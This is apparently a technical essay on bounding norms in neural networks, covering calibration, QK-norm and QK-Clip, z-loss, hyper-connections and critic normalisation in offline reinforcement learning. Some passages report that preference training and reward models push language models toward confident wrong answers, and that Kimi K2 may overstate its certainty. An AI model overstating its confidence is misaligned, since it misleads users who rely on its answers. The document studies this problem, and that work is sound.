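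The penalty is the most informative comparison for judging the case for bounds. It made the logits almost as short as LogitNorm did, but detection got worse than with no penalty, so short logits alone were not enough to improve detection. The penalty shortened the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images about equally, whereas LogitNorm left familiar images with logits three times as long as those of the house numbers. LogitNorm could do this because it fixes the norm only inside the training loss. At test time, Wei and colleagues computed confidence from the raw logits, whose length could vary.

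The same experiment shows that small logits can ruin calibration. Without temperature scaling, the LogitNorm network had an ECE of 66.95%, against 3.20% for cross-entropy, because it was underconfident. With ten logits whose norm was 1.48, it could not give any answer a probability above about 0.35, yet it was right about 95% of the time. Temperature scaling with a T below 1, which enlarges the logits, reduced its ECE to 0.41%, compared with 0.66% for cross-entropy after temperature scaling.

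### The ceiling that a bound sets

A bound on norms does give a guarantee about confidence. Suppose the last layer computes the logit for each class k as the dot product of a weight vector w_k and the final hidden state h, with no added constant. If every hidden state has norm at most R and every class's weight vector has norm at most W, the size of a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two norms:

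−RW ≤ z_k ≤ RW

Two logits can therefore differ by at most 2RW. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of the largest logit gives

p_top = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_top))

where the sum runs over the other K − 1 classes. Each term in the sum is at least exp(−2RW), so

p_top ≤ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−2RW))

The network reaches this ceiling when the top class's weight vector points exactly along h and all the others point exactly the opposite way, each at its maximum length. The ceiling depends on the number of classes, and the table gives it for ten classes and for the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model:

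| RW | Ceiling, 10 classes | Ceiling, 50,257 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.978 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.9996 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.99999998 | 0.9999 |

Because RW sits inside an exponential, the ceiling goes from severe to meaningless over a narrow range. For ten classes, a limit of 1 would make a good classifier useless as a source of probabilities, and a limit of 5 restrains nothing in practice. For a chosen ceiling c, the formula rearranges to

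RW = ½ · ln((K − 1) · c / (1 − c))

If R is the maximum norm of the hidden state and W is the maximum norm of an output vector, capping confidence at 0.9 requires RW to be about 2.2 for ten classes and 6.5 for GPT-2's vocabulary. The smallest GPT-2 has hidden states with 768 entries, so their norm after the last normalisation layer is about √768, or 27.7, before any learned scale and shift. Keeping confidence below 0.9 would then require each token's output vector to have a norm below about 0.23. Whether bounding the hidden state limits confidence therefore depends on the output weights.

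LogitNorm's ceiling on confidence has the same form, with 1/τ in place of RW. Wei and colleagues calculated that for ten classes and τ = 1 the training loss cannot fall below about 0.797, which corresponds to a probability of 0.45. A minimum loss this high can make training difficult, so they used τ = 0.04 on CIFAR-10. LogitNorm worked at that setting, but the ceiling there differs from 1 only in the 21st decimal place, so the benefit cannot have come from capping confidence.

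A bound also does not correct wrong answers. Suppose a two-class network gives the wrong answer with logits of 3 and −3, which is a probability of 0.998. If a bound shrinks the logits to 1 and −1, the probability falls to 0.88, but the answer is still wrong. A system that always acts on the top answer behaves as before. Lower confidence helps if the system hands uncertain cases to a person, but only when wrong answers lose more confidence than right ones. If both fall together, the operator has to lower the confidence threshold, and the same cases go through without review.

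### Far from the training data

Overconfidence can also arise with no norm growth during training at all. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU functions and linear layers. The proof starts from the fact that such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

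f(x) = Vx + a

Multiplying an input x by an ever larger number α moves it outward along a straight ray. Since there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on the logits are αVx + a, and the gaps between them grow linearly with α, so the softmax gives one class a probability that tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every input, provided that no region's table V has two identical rows, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak.

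For example, if the gap between two logits is 0.5α, the top answer has a probability of 0.62 at α = 1 and 0.993 at α = 10. With a temperature of 5, the probability still reaches 0.993, but at α = 50. Capping the weights does not prevent this either, because the hidden state grows with the input while the weights stay fixed.

A bound on the final hidden state prevents confidence from converging to 1 far from the training data. Suppose the hidden state far out on the ray is αu + b, where u and b are fixed vectors and α grows with distance. A normalisation layer's output then approaches a fixed vector in the direction of u, so the logits approach finite values. Those values may still give one class a probability close to 1, and the bound does not push the probabilities towards an even split. Radial basis function networks do better because they score an input by its closeness to stored training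 examples. Hein and colleagues prove that, far from all the examples, these networks give each of K classes a probability close to 1/K.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far apart images can be. They instead trained image networks to give even probabilities on random noise, using a search to find the nearby noise images with the highest confidence. They report that this greatly reduced confidence on noise and also lowered it on unrelated kinds of image. The theorem also does not cover standard transformers, because their attention and normalisation layers are not linear within regions.

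Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, took a different approach. An ordinary network uses one value for each weight. A Bayesian one uses a spread of plausible values and averages the predictions they give. With a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread over the last layer's weights, the probability of the first of two answers is approximately 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where

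z = μ·h / √(1 + (π/8) · hᵀΣh)

Here h is the hidden state, μ is the mean of the weights, and Σ is their covariance. Further from the data, h gets longer, so μ·h grows, but the uncertainty in the denominator grows at the same rate and z levels off. With a single weight of mean 2 and variance 4, the probability is 0.78 at h = 1 and 0.83 at h = 100. In an ordinary network with a fixed weight of 2, the probability rises from 0.88 to practically 1 over the same range.

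This caps confidence without capping the hidden state. The limit it guarantees is

1 / (1 + exp(−‖μ‖ / √(π/8 · λ)))

where λ is the variance of the weights in the direction where they vary least. The norm of the average weights appears in the numerator, so norm growth loosens the guarantee unless the uncertainty grows too.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested this on noise images with every pixel value multiplied by 100. A network that distinguished two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes had an average confidence of 98.9% on this noise. Temperature scaling lowered it only to 97.6%, but the Bayesian last layer lowered it to 50.6%, close to chance. Confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. The Bayesian approximation does not move the boundary between two classes, so the network's predictions did not change.

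The theorems cover only two classes, and the last-layer approximation, which takes little compute, did not always work with more than two. On noise scaled up by a factor of 2,000, it reduced a ten-class CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but a network trained on handwritten digits was still 99.9% confident. Applying a similar approximation to the weights of every layer reduced that to 55.6%.

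### When a longer hidden state means less confidence

In the table of LogitNorm results, even the cross-entropy network produced slightly shorter logit vectors for images of house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images. Length can therefore help to identify unfamiliar inputs, and forcing every vector to the same length would remove that information.

Norms also help to set confidence in language models, but larger norms can lower it. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", units in the last layer with unusually large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so higher entropy means lower confidence.

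These neurons add length to the residual stream in directions that have little direct effect on the logits. The final normalisation layer then divides the whole vector by its new length, which shrinks the components that do affect the logits. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 0), and the gap between two logits is five times the first entry after rescaling to length 1. The second entry has no direct effect on the logits. The gap is 5 and the top probability is 0.993. If a neuron adds 4 to the second entry, the vector becomes (3, 4), with length 5, and the first entry after rescaling is 0.6. The gap falls to 3 and the top probability to 0.953, so lengthening the hidden state has made the model less confident.

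To check the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activity at its average value and measured the effect on the loss, once with the normalisation layer free to respond and once with its scaling frozen. Freezing the scaling made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, sometimes most of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including models with up to 7 billion weights.

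The neurons seem to act as a hedge. In GPT-2 Small, one slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented large losses on confident mistakes. It was especially active in repeated text, where the model can predict the next token with high confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activity at the average from a passage's first appearance, the model's entropy during the repetition fell by up to 70%.

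This complicates any plan to make language models more cautious by limiting hidden states. Projecting (3, 4) back to length 3 keeps its direction, so the final normalisation layer produces the same result and confidence doesn't change. Clipping each entry at 3 gives (3, 3), which raises the probability from 0.953 to 0.972. Limiting the neurons' large output weights could also weaken the hedge. Training kept these weights large despite weight decay, which Stolfo and colleagues take as a sign that the neurons matter for performance.

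### Language models after preference training

Language models often start out well calibrated, but lose much of that calibration when they are trained to be assistants. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of this difference. The theory predicts that models trained to predict text with the cross-entropy loss will, under certain conditions, give calibrated answers. It gives no reason to expect calibrated answers after RLHF, direct preference optimisation (DPO) or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DPO trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and RLVR uses an automatic check of whether an answer is correct.

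A small calculation shows why the training signal matters. Suppose that, on many questions a model cannot tell apart, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model picks A with probability p, the average reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The average reward is highest at p = 1, where p is the probability of answering A, so it favours certainty about an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. A KL penalty reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(average reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.05 and reference probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for the other answer, the probability of A rises to 0.988.

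This calculation doesn't involve norms. A network may reach 0.988 by increasing its logits, but the objective sets that target. A cap on the logits could keep the probability below 0.988, but it would apply equally to questions where A is right 99% of the time.

In experiments, the training method has a large effect on calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, in several ways on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses cross-entropy on example answers, left the model well calibrated, while reinforcement learning and DPO made its calibration worse. The DPO run clipped every gradient to a norm of at most 1, so limiting the size of updates did not prevent the damage. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), RLVR on mathematics problems raised the average confidence of the larger Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its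 reasoning became more accurate, but it was overconfident even when its answers were wrong.

Explanations for the effect of preference training also focus on what the training favours. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the effect to "preference collapse", in which a model learns to favour some responses excessively and does the same on multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that benchmarks add to the problem because most of them give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

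*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives the account closest to norm growth, describing "margin inflation" over successive stages of training. It reports that DPO and RLVR multiplied the number of confident false answers by up to 13.7 in two families of open models. But margins can also widen without norm growth if the vectors change direction. The paper attributes the problem to unconstrained optimisation of rewards, which again places the cause in the training signal.

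*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) corrects overconfidence with a single temperature, learned by comparing the trained assistant with the original model. As with image classifiers, this shows that rescaling the logits can correct much of the error, but it does not establish that norm growth caused it.

Other methods change the training signal rather than the norms. *Restoring Calibration* reduced the ECE of several preference-trained models from 14–20% to 2–7% by fine-tuning them for calibration. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) instead trained a model to state its confidence as a number alongside its answer. Training for calibration cut the ECE of these numbers from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 0.345 to 0.358. The paper's analysis of hidden states suggests that the original model already had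 a weak signal of how reliable its answers were, and that training improved how well the model expressed it.

An experiment could more cleanly separate the effect of norm growth from that of changes in direction. Researchers would record the norms of the final hidden states and output weights before and after preference training, then rescale the trained model's vectors to their old norms without changing their directions. If this restored calibration, norm growth would explain the overconfidence. Otherwise, the cause would be the change in the vectors' directions, which limiting their norms would not reverse.

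## Can bounds stop training itself from running away?

Bounds can stop training from running away in at least two cases. In large transformers, the scores that determine which tokens a model draws on can grow until training fails, and developers now routinely limit them. In reinforcement learning, a network learns partly from its own estimates of future reward, so errors in those estimates can compound, and normalising the hidden states can prevent this. These bounds make training more stable and sometimes improve task scores, but the experiments did not test whether the trained models behave more safely.

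### How attention scores grow

An attention layer contains several heads. For every token, each head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then scores each pair of tokens with a dot product:

z_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

Here q_i is the query of token i, k_j is the key of token j, and d is the number of entries in each. A softmax turns these scores, called attention logits, into weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. Attention logits are internal to the model, unlike the output logits of the earlier sections, which set the model's confidence in its answers.

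Queries and keys both come from learned weights, so doubling both sets of weights quadruples the attention logits. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found that attention logits grew because queries and keys got longer, not because they pointed in more similar directions. This growth can reinforce itself. *QUEST* (2026) describes how a token with a long key draws attention away from tokens with shorter keys, which then contribute less to the weight updates. It also describes how the long key can make related queries longer.

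As the logits grow, the attention weights concentrate on single tokens. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) measures this with the entropy of the attention weights, −Σ a · ln a, which falls from 1.39 for four equal weights to 0 when one token has all the weight. The paper reports that entropy collapse and unstable training appear together, but this does not establish that one causes the other.

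Attention can lock onto one token at fairly modest logits. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves that a head choosing among N tokens can give one of them a weight of p only if its logits span at least

ln((N − 1) · p / (1 − p))

Giving one token among 1,000 an attention weight of 0.99 requires a logit span of 11.5. Training failures involve far larger values. In the runs by Wortsman and colleagues, every model whose largest attention logit exceeded 10,000 diverged, meaning its loss rose and did not recover. They fitted a curve to the logits of smaller models and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed this threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. The model diverged when they trained it.

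They also tested large logits directly by forcing the largest attention logit in a small network to a chosen size. The loss got worse at around 1,000. At 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention or other intermediate layers, which can predict each token only from the one before. This is good evidence that very large attention logits are themselves harmful.

One likely reason is that when logits are large, a small training step can switch a head's attention from one token to another. If two tokens have logits of 500 and 495, softmax gives the first a weight of 0.993. Raising the second logit by 2%, to 504.9, reduces the first token's weight to 0.007. But softmax cannot be the whole explanation, because Wortsman and colleagues saw the same growth and instability when they replaced it with a function that treats each logit separately.

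### Normalising queries and keys

The most common remedy is query-key normalisation, or QK-norm, which rescales each query and key before the dot product. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) gives a version with no learned parts:

q → q / √(mean of the squared entries of q + 0.000001)

The same rule applies to keys. Each vector then has a length of at most √d, so the dot product is at most d and the attention logit is at most √d. For a head with 128 entries, logits can range from −11.3 to 11.3. That span of 22.6 is enough to put 99% of the attention on one token in a text of 60 million tokens. QK-norm therefore still allows sharply focused attention and prevents only logit growth beyond this range.

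Wortsman and colleagues trained small transformers with and without QK-norm at learning rates spanning three orders of magnitude. Models without QK-norm diverged at high learning rates, and larger models diverged at lower rates than smaller ones. A model with 1.2 billion weights trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3 when it used QK-norm. The comparison is unusually informative because the researchers could produce the failure on demand and show that a bound prevented it.

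The bound depends on what the normalisation covers. Some models normalise all the heads of a layer together, which fixes their combined length but not each head's share. With 32 heads of 128 entries each, a head with an equal share has logits of at most 11.3, but a head that took the whole length of both the query and key vectors could reach 362. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) reports this problem with the layer-wise normalisation used in OLMo-3, an open language model. The attention logits kept growing, a few heads dominated, and the gradients eventually spiked. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth. Wortsman and colleagues had also found that normalising each head worked better.

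Training can also undo the bound by enlarging the learned scale that follows many normalisation layers. This probably explains why *DriveZero* (2026), a report on a self-driving system, gives 5,125 as the largest dot product between a query and a key with QK-norm, far more than a head of ordinary size could produce without a learned scale. The growth may have moved to a part of the network that the bound did not cover, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where a LayerNorm limited the hidden state and the output weights grew instead.

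### Capping the attention logits

Soft-capping limits the attention logits themselves. It replaces each logit z with

c · tanh(z / c)

where c is the cap. Small logits hardly change, and large ones level off just below c. With c = 30, a logit of 10 becomes 9.6 and a logit of 100 becomes 29.9.

The cap also weakens the training signal, because it multiplies the gradient that reaches the original logit by 1 − tanh²(z/c). This factor is 0.90 for a logit of 10 but only 0.005 for a logit of 100, so training can do little to shrink a logit that is already far above the cap. Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed the language model Kimi K2, rejected soft-capping for a related reason. *Kimi K2* (2025) points out that the dot products can still grow excessively before the cap applies.

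They needed a remedy because they trained with Muon, the optimiser that gives each update about the same strength in every direction. In a test run with 53 billion weights, the largest attention logit soon passed 1,000. They had seen such explosions less often with AdamW. Their explanation starts from a bound on the dot product:

|q_i · k_j| ≤ ‖x_i‖ · ‖x_j‖ · ‖W_q‖ · ‖W_k‖

Here x_i and x_j are the hidden states that enter the layer, and W_q and W_k are the weight matrices that turn them into queries and keys. The norm of each matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. A normalisation layer already limits the size of the hidden states, so the growth must come mainly from the weights. The developers hypothesise that Muon's updates are more likely to line up with directions in which the weights are already strong, and that multiplying W_q by W_k compounds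 the effect.

QK-norm was not an option for them either. Kimi K2 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which saves memory by storing a compressed summary of each token and never builds the full keys when it generates text. They therefore designed QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights. After each training step, it looks up the largest attention logit that each head produced on the current batch and computes

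s = min(1, threshold / largest logit)

QK-Clip then multiplies the head's query and key weights by √s each. With a threshold of 100 and a largest logit of 400, s is 0.25, so both sets of weights halve and the logits fall to a quarter. In MLA, all heads share some key weights. QK-Clip leaves these unchanged to avoid affecting other heads, and multiplies the matching query weights by s instead of √s.

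Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, and its developers trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens with a threshold of 100 for the attention logits. The largest logit rose quickly to 100, stayed there, and began to fall after about 30% of the training steps. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads were clipped at least once. After that, every head stayed below the threshold without clipping. The training loss had no spikes.

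Nobody trained a second Kimi K2 without QK-Clip, so this run alone cannot show what the clipping prevented. The logits did grow under plain Muon in the 53-billion-weight run, but that model was much smaller. The developers compared matched models of 3 billion weights with and without clipping, using a stricter threshold of 30. Clipping made almost no difference to the loss or to scores on later tests. That supports their claim that QK-Clip does no harm, but these models were small enough to train well without it.

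A threshold of 100 is also far too high to stop attention from locking onto one token. It seems to be useful because it keeps the weights well short of the range where Wortsman and colleagues saw learning deteriorate. QK-Clip checks only the logits that arise on training batches, so a different text could produce larger ones after training ends.

### How newer models handle attention

*DriveZero* used QK-Clip with a threshold of 1,000, which removed the loss spikes that occurred in training without it. The largest dot product with QK-Clip was 995. The developers also measured how much the trained network's outputs changed when they converted it from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, a common way to reduce the memory and computation a model needs. The largest change was 0.768 with QK-norm and 0.047 with QK-Clip. Bounding internal numbers with QK-Clip therefore kept the deployed network closer to the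 one that was trained, which is useful for safety testing but doesn't show whether the original drives well.

Other work favours normalisation. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) applies QK-norm to MLA by storing scale factors instead of full keys. In a comparison of two models with 400 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, the normalised one had a lower loss than the one with QK-Clip throughout training. *Learning Less Is More* takes the gentler approach of lowering the learning rate for queries and keys in the upper layers, so that these layers do not focus sharply on features that the lower layers are still learning.

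Developers have also changed the optimiser. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes applying Muon to each head's query weights separately instead of to all heads at once. DeepSeek reports better performance than with ordinary Muon and gives the differences between heads as its reason. The change also fits *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, which attributes Muon's instability partly to updates that tie heads together.

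*Kimi K3* (2026) describes Moonshot's next large model, which has 2.8 trillion weights and a different attention design, built around a mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention. According to hfviewer, a site that charts the architectures of published models, three of every four attention layers use this mechanism, and it rescales every key to a fixed length.

Clipping can do damage when large attention logits are part of how a model works. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) studied fine-tuning in which a model learns from another copy of itself, the teacher. About 27 heads had logits above 100 before this training began, and the paper describes these logits as large by design. The largest logit changed by no more than 1% during fine-tuning, so there was no explosion for clipping to prevent.

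QK-Clip made results worse with the optimiser that the paper proposes, which uses the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's. Shrinking one head's query weights by 10% created a difference of 1.9% of the matrix's norm, while learning created only 0.1–0.3%, so the optimiser responded mostly to the clipping. Clipping the teacher by the same factor removed this false signal, so the harm came from how the bound interacted with this optimiser, not from smaller logits themselves.

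### Drift in the output logits

The output logits can all rise or fall together without limit and leave the model's predictions unchanged, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on the differences between them. When Wortsman and colleagues trained a small transformer at a high learning rate, its logits drifted to very negative values towards the end of training, and training became unstable.

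Large offsets cause problems partly because of rounding. Many training runs store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. For magnitudes between 128 and 256, it can represent only whole numbers, so logits of −200.2 and −199.9 both round to −200.

The usual remedy is the z-loss, an extra training term based on the sum Z in the softmax:

z-loss = 0.0001 · (ln Z)², where Z = Σ exp(z_j)

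For logits of (2, 1, 0), ln Z is 2.41 and the penalty is 0.0006. Logits of (102, 101, 100) give the same probabilities, but ln Z is 102.41 and the penalty is 1.05. Training can remove nearly all of this penalty by lowering the three logits by the same amount.

When Wortsman and colleagues trained models without weight decay, the output logits diverged at every model size. The z-loss fixed the problem, and weight decay also helped in the larger models. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026), a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity, still uses the z-loss with the same coefficient.

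The z-loss does not limit confidence. Logits of (0, −50, −50) have a Z of almost 1, so the penalty is close to zero, even though the model gives the first answer nearly all the probability. The penalty controls the overall level of the logits but lets the gaps between them grow. Adding it for stability is therefore no reason to expect better calibration.

### Limits on the residual stream

The residual stream can also amplify a signal from layer to layer. Hyper-connections, a recent design, replace the single stream with several parallel ones and mix them at every layer using a learned table of numbers. This gives the model more ways to combine information, but the mixing can also amplify the signal.

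Suppose a network has two streams, and each layer sets each stream to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.3 times the other's old value. One layer turns values of (10, 10) into (12, 12), and sixty such layers would multiply them by about 56,000.

In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek saw this kind of growth in a language model with 27 billion weights. The gain, the largest factor by which the combined mixing tables could magnify the signal, peaked at about 3,000. The loss jumped unexpectedly at around step 12,000, and the gradients were irregular.

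In preliminary tests, hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027, and the mixing tables alone accounted for 0.022 of that. Xie and colleagues therefore kept the tables but required them to be doubly stochastic, meaning that every entry is non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. For example, if two streams have values (10, 0) and each keeps 0.9 of its own value and takes 0.1 of the other's, the result is (9, 1). The total stays at 10, and the length falls from 10 to 9.06.

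A doubly stochastic table cannot lengthen a vector, and the product of any number of them is also doubly stochastic, so the guarantee holds at any depth. This differs from limits on individual layers that multiply into a very loose overall limit. The network produces these tables by making all the entries positive and then alternately rescaling the rows and columns, 20 times each. The resulting tables are only approximately doubly stochastic, and the largest gain in the 27-billion-weight model was about 1.6, compared with about 3,000 before.

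Xie and colleagues compared an ordinary residual stream with both versions of hyper-connections. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Ordinary stream | Hyper-connections | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

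Most of the improvement came from hyper-connections, even in their unstable form. The constraint raised scores slightly on most tests but lowered them slightly on MATH. Its main benefit was a smoother training run, though training took about 6.7% longer. DeepSeek later used it in a released model, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports.

The constraint has drawn two criticisms. *mHC-lite* (2026) argues that the small errors left by the repeated rescaling can accumulate in deep networks. It instead builds each table as a weighted average of permutations, which reorder the streams, so the table is exactly doubly stochastic. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that the constraint limits what the mixing can express.

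Even an exact constraint only stops the mixing from multiplying the residual stream. It doesn't limit the stream's size, because each layer still adds its own output and those additions can accumulate.

### Large values that do useful work

Some of the largest numbers in a language model, called massive activations, serve a purpose. They are a few entries in the hidden states of a few tokens, and they are far larger than the rest. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that they appear abruptly in a single layer, and that the hidden states containing them keep nearly the same direction in later layers.

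Normalisation helps to explain the steady direction. If a hidden state is (1000, 1, −1, 1), rescaling it to length 1 gives about (1, 0.001, −0.001, 0.001). Changing any of the small entries barely alters the result, so later layers receive almost the same vector whatever the input text.

Massive activations often accompany attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention without carrying relevant information. The first token of a text is a common sink. Sinks arise because softmax weights must sum to 1. A head that attends to, say, the subject of a verb must still assign all its attention weight when the text has no verb, and assigning it to a sink adds little to the residual stream.

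A designer can provide this option directly by adding a learned constant b to the softmax as if it were the logit of an extra, empty token. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this has the same effect as multiplying all the ordinary attention weights by a gate:

gate = Z / (Z + exp(b)), where Z = Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose b is 3 and a head has two tokens with logits of 1 and 0, so neither matches its query well. Z is then 3.7 and the gate is 0.16, so the head contributes little. If the first token matches the query well enough to raise its logit to 6, Z is about 404 and the gate opens to 0.95, making the head active.

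Gated attention adds a separate gate to each head's output. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), the gate multiplies the hidden state by a learned vector and passes the result through a sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1. The gate can then bring the head's output close to zero without an attention sink.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tested several kinds of gate, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) summarises the main figures. Without a gate, the first token received 46.7% of the attention, and the largest activation averaged about 1,053. With a separate gate for each head, these fell to 4.8% and about 94. On RULER, a test of how well a model uses long texts, at 128,000 tokens the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7.

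A gate shared by all heads also reduced the massive activations, but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention, so sinks do not depend on massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that, to remove sinks, the gate also has to respond to the current hidden state. Separate gates for each head that did this removed sinks and nearly all the massive activations, with little effect on how well the model predicted text. Gates fixed in advance, or tied only to a token's identity or position, left strong sinks.

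These results favour removing the need for a large value over capping it. If the 1,000 in the example above were clipped to 10, the other entries' share after normalisation would rise about a hundredfold, and the steady vector that later layers had learned to use would start to vary with the text. Gated attention reduced the large values without capping them, because it gave the network a better way to achieve the same effect. The long-text evidence in *Do New Attention Mechanisms* comes from a model with 15 billion weights, but much larger models have since adopted the design. According to hfviewer, every fourth attention layer of Kimi K3 has an output gate.

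### Value estimates that feed on themselves

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning in which a network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

target = reward + discount · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is taken over all the actions available there. The network computes that maximum from its own estimates, so those estimates help set the target it learns from.

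Taking the maximum favours overestimates. Suppose every action has a true value of 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The average error is zero, but the largest estimate averages 0.5 with two actions and 0.998 with ten. Training uses this inflated value in the target, which raises the estimates for earlier situations too.

An agent that can act in the world will often try an action it overrates, receive less reward than it predicted, and correct its estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, so it can't test an overrated action that is missing from the record, and its estimate stays too high.

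*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) calls the resulting loop self-excitation. Raising the estimate for one situation also raises the estimates for similar ones, including the next situation, whose value sets the target. If the target rises more than the estimate, each update widens the gap it was meant to close. The paper derives a measure of this effect that can predict divergence.

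The paper's remedy is to use LayerNorm in the critic, the network that estimates the values. In the first section's example, a single weight v grew without limit because the next situation's value was always twice the first's, as happens when its hidden state is twice as long. If normalisation gives both hidden states a length of 1, the target falls from 1.8v to 0.9v, which is closer to zero than v. Each step then multiplies v by 0.99, so a weight that starts at 1 shrinks to 0.37 after a hundred steps.

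Normalisation also caps the estimate. If the last layer multiplies the hidden state h by a vector of weights w, then

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖h‖

LayerNorm gives a hidden state of 256 entries a length of 16, before any learned scale and shift. If the output weight vector w has norm 2, no estimate can exceed 32. This limit holds for every situation and action, including those missing from the recorded data, where overestimates are most harmful. But if training increases the norm of w to 20, the limit rises to 320, so a lasting limit on the estimates requires limiting the output weights too.

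The right cap depends on the task. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount is 0.9, the true value cannot exceed 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so a cap of 32 still allows estimates more than three times that maximum. With a discount of 0.99, true values can reach 100, and a critic with the same cap could not represent the values of the best situations. A capped critic's estimates can also settle at the cap and stay wrong. Training would then be stable, but the agent would still prefer the overrated action.

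The 2023 paper reports that LayerNorm gave better performance in various settings and biased the agent's choices less than the usual alternative, which keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour. Its analysis covers only offline learning, because new experience keeps changing the conditions the theory assumes are stable.

*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea to most of the network in a design called SimbaV2. SimbaV2 fixes the length of hidden states at 1 and does the same for the weight vectors of each linear layer, with a separate learned scale. It also rescales the rewards using running statistics to keep their size steady during training.

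Rescaling observations to a fixed length can destroy information. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so they become identical. SimbaV2 prevents this by adding an entry with a constant value before rescaling. If the constant is 3, the observations become (3, 4, 3) and (6, 8, 3), which rescale to about (0.51, 0.69, 0.51) and (0.57, 0.77, 0.29), so the network can still tell them apart.

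SimbaV2's critic also predicts probabilities over a fixed set of possible values instead of a single number. If those values run from −10 to 10, the critic's estimate, which is their probability-weighted average, must stay in that range however large the network's weights become. Without this bound, a normalised critic's estimates can still grow as its output weights grow.

### What the stable models went on to do

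The developers and researchers in this section judged their bounds by loss curves, gradients, rounding errors and task scores. Those measures are sensible for their purpose, because a failed run can waste a lot of computing. But they don't establish how a model behaves after training succeeds, which depends heavily on what the training rewards.

Kimi K2's attention logits stayed within their limit throughout initial training. In a later stage, however, the model judged its own answers against written criteria that favoured clear, decisive responses and penalised some kinds of hedging. *Kimi K2* acknowledges that the model may therefore sometimes overstate its certainty.

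## Do steadier hidden-state norms make reward models harder to exploit?

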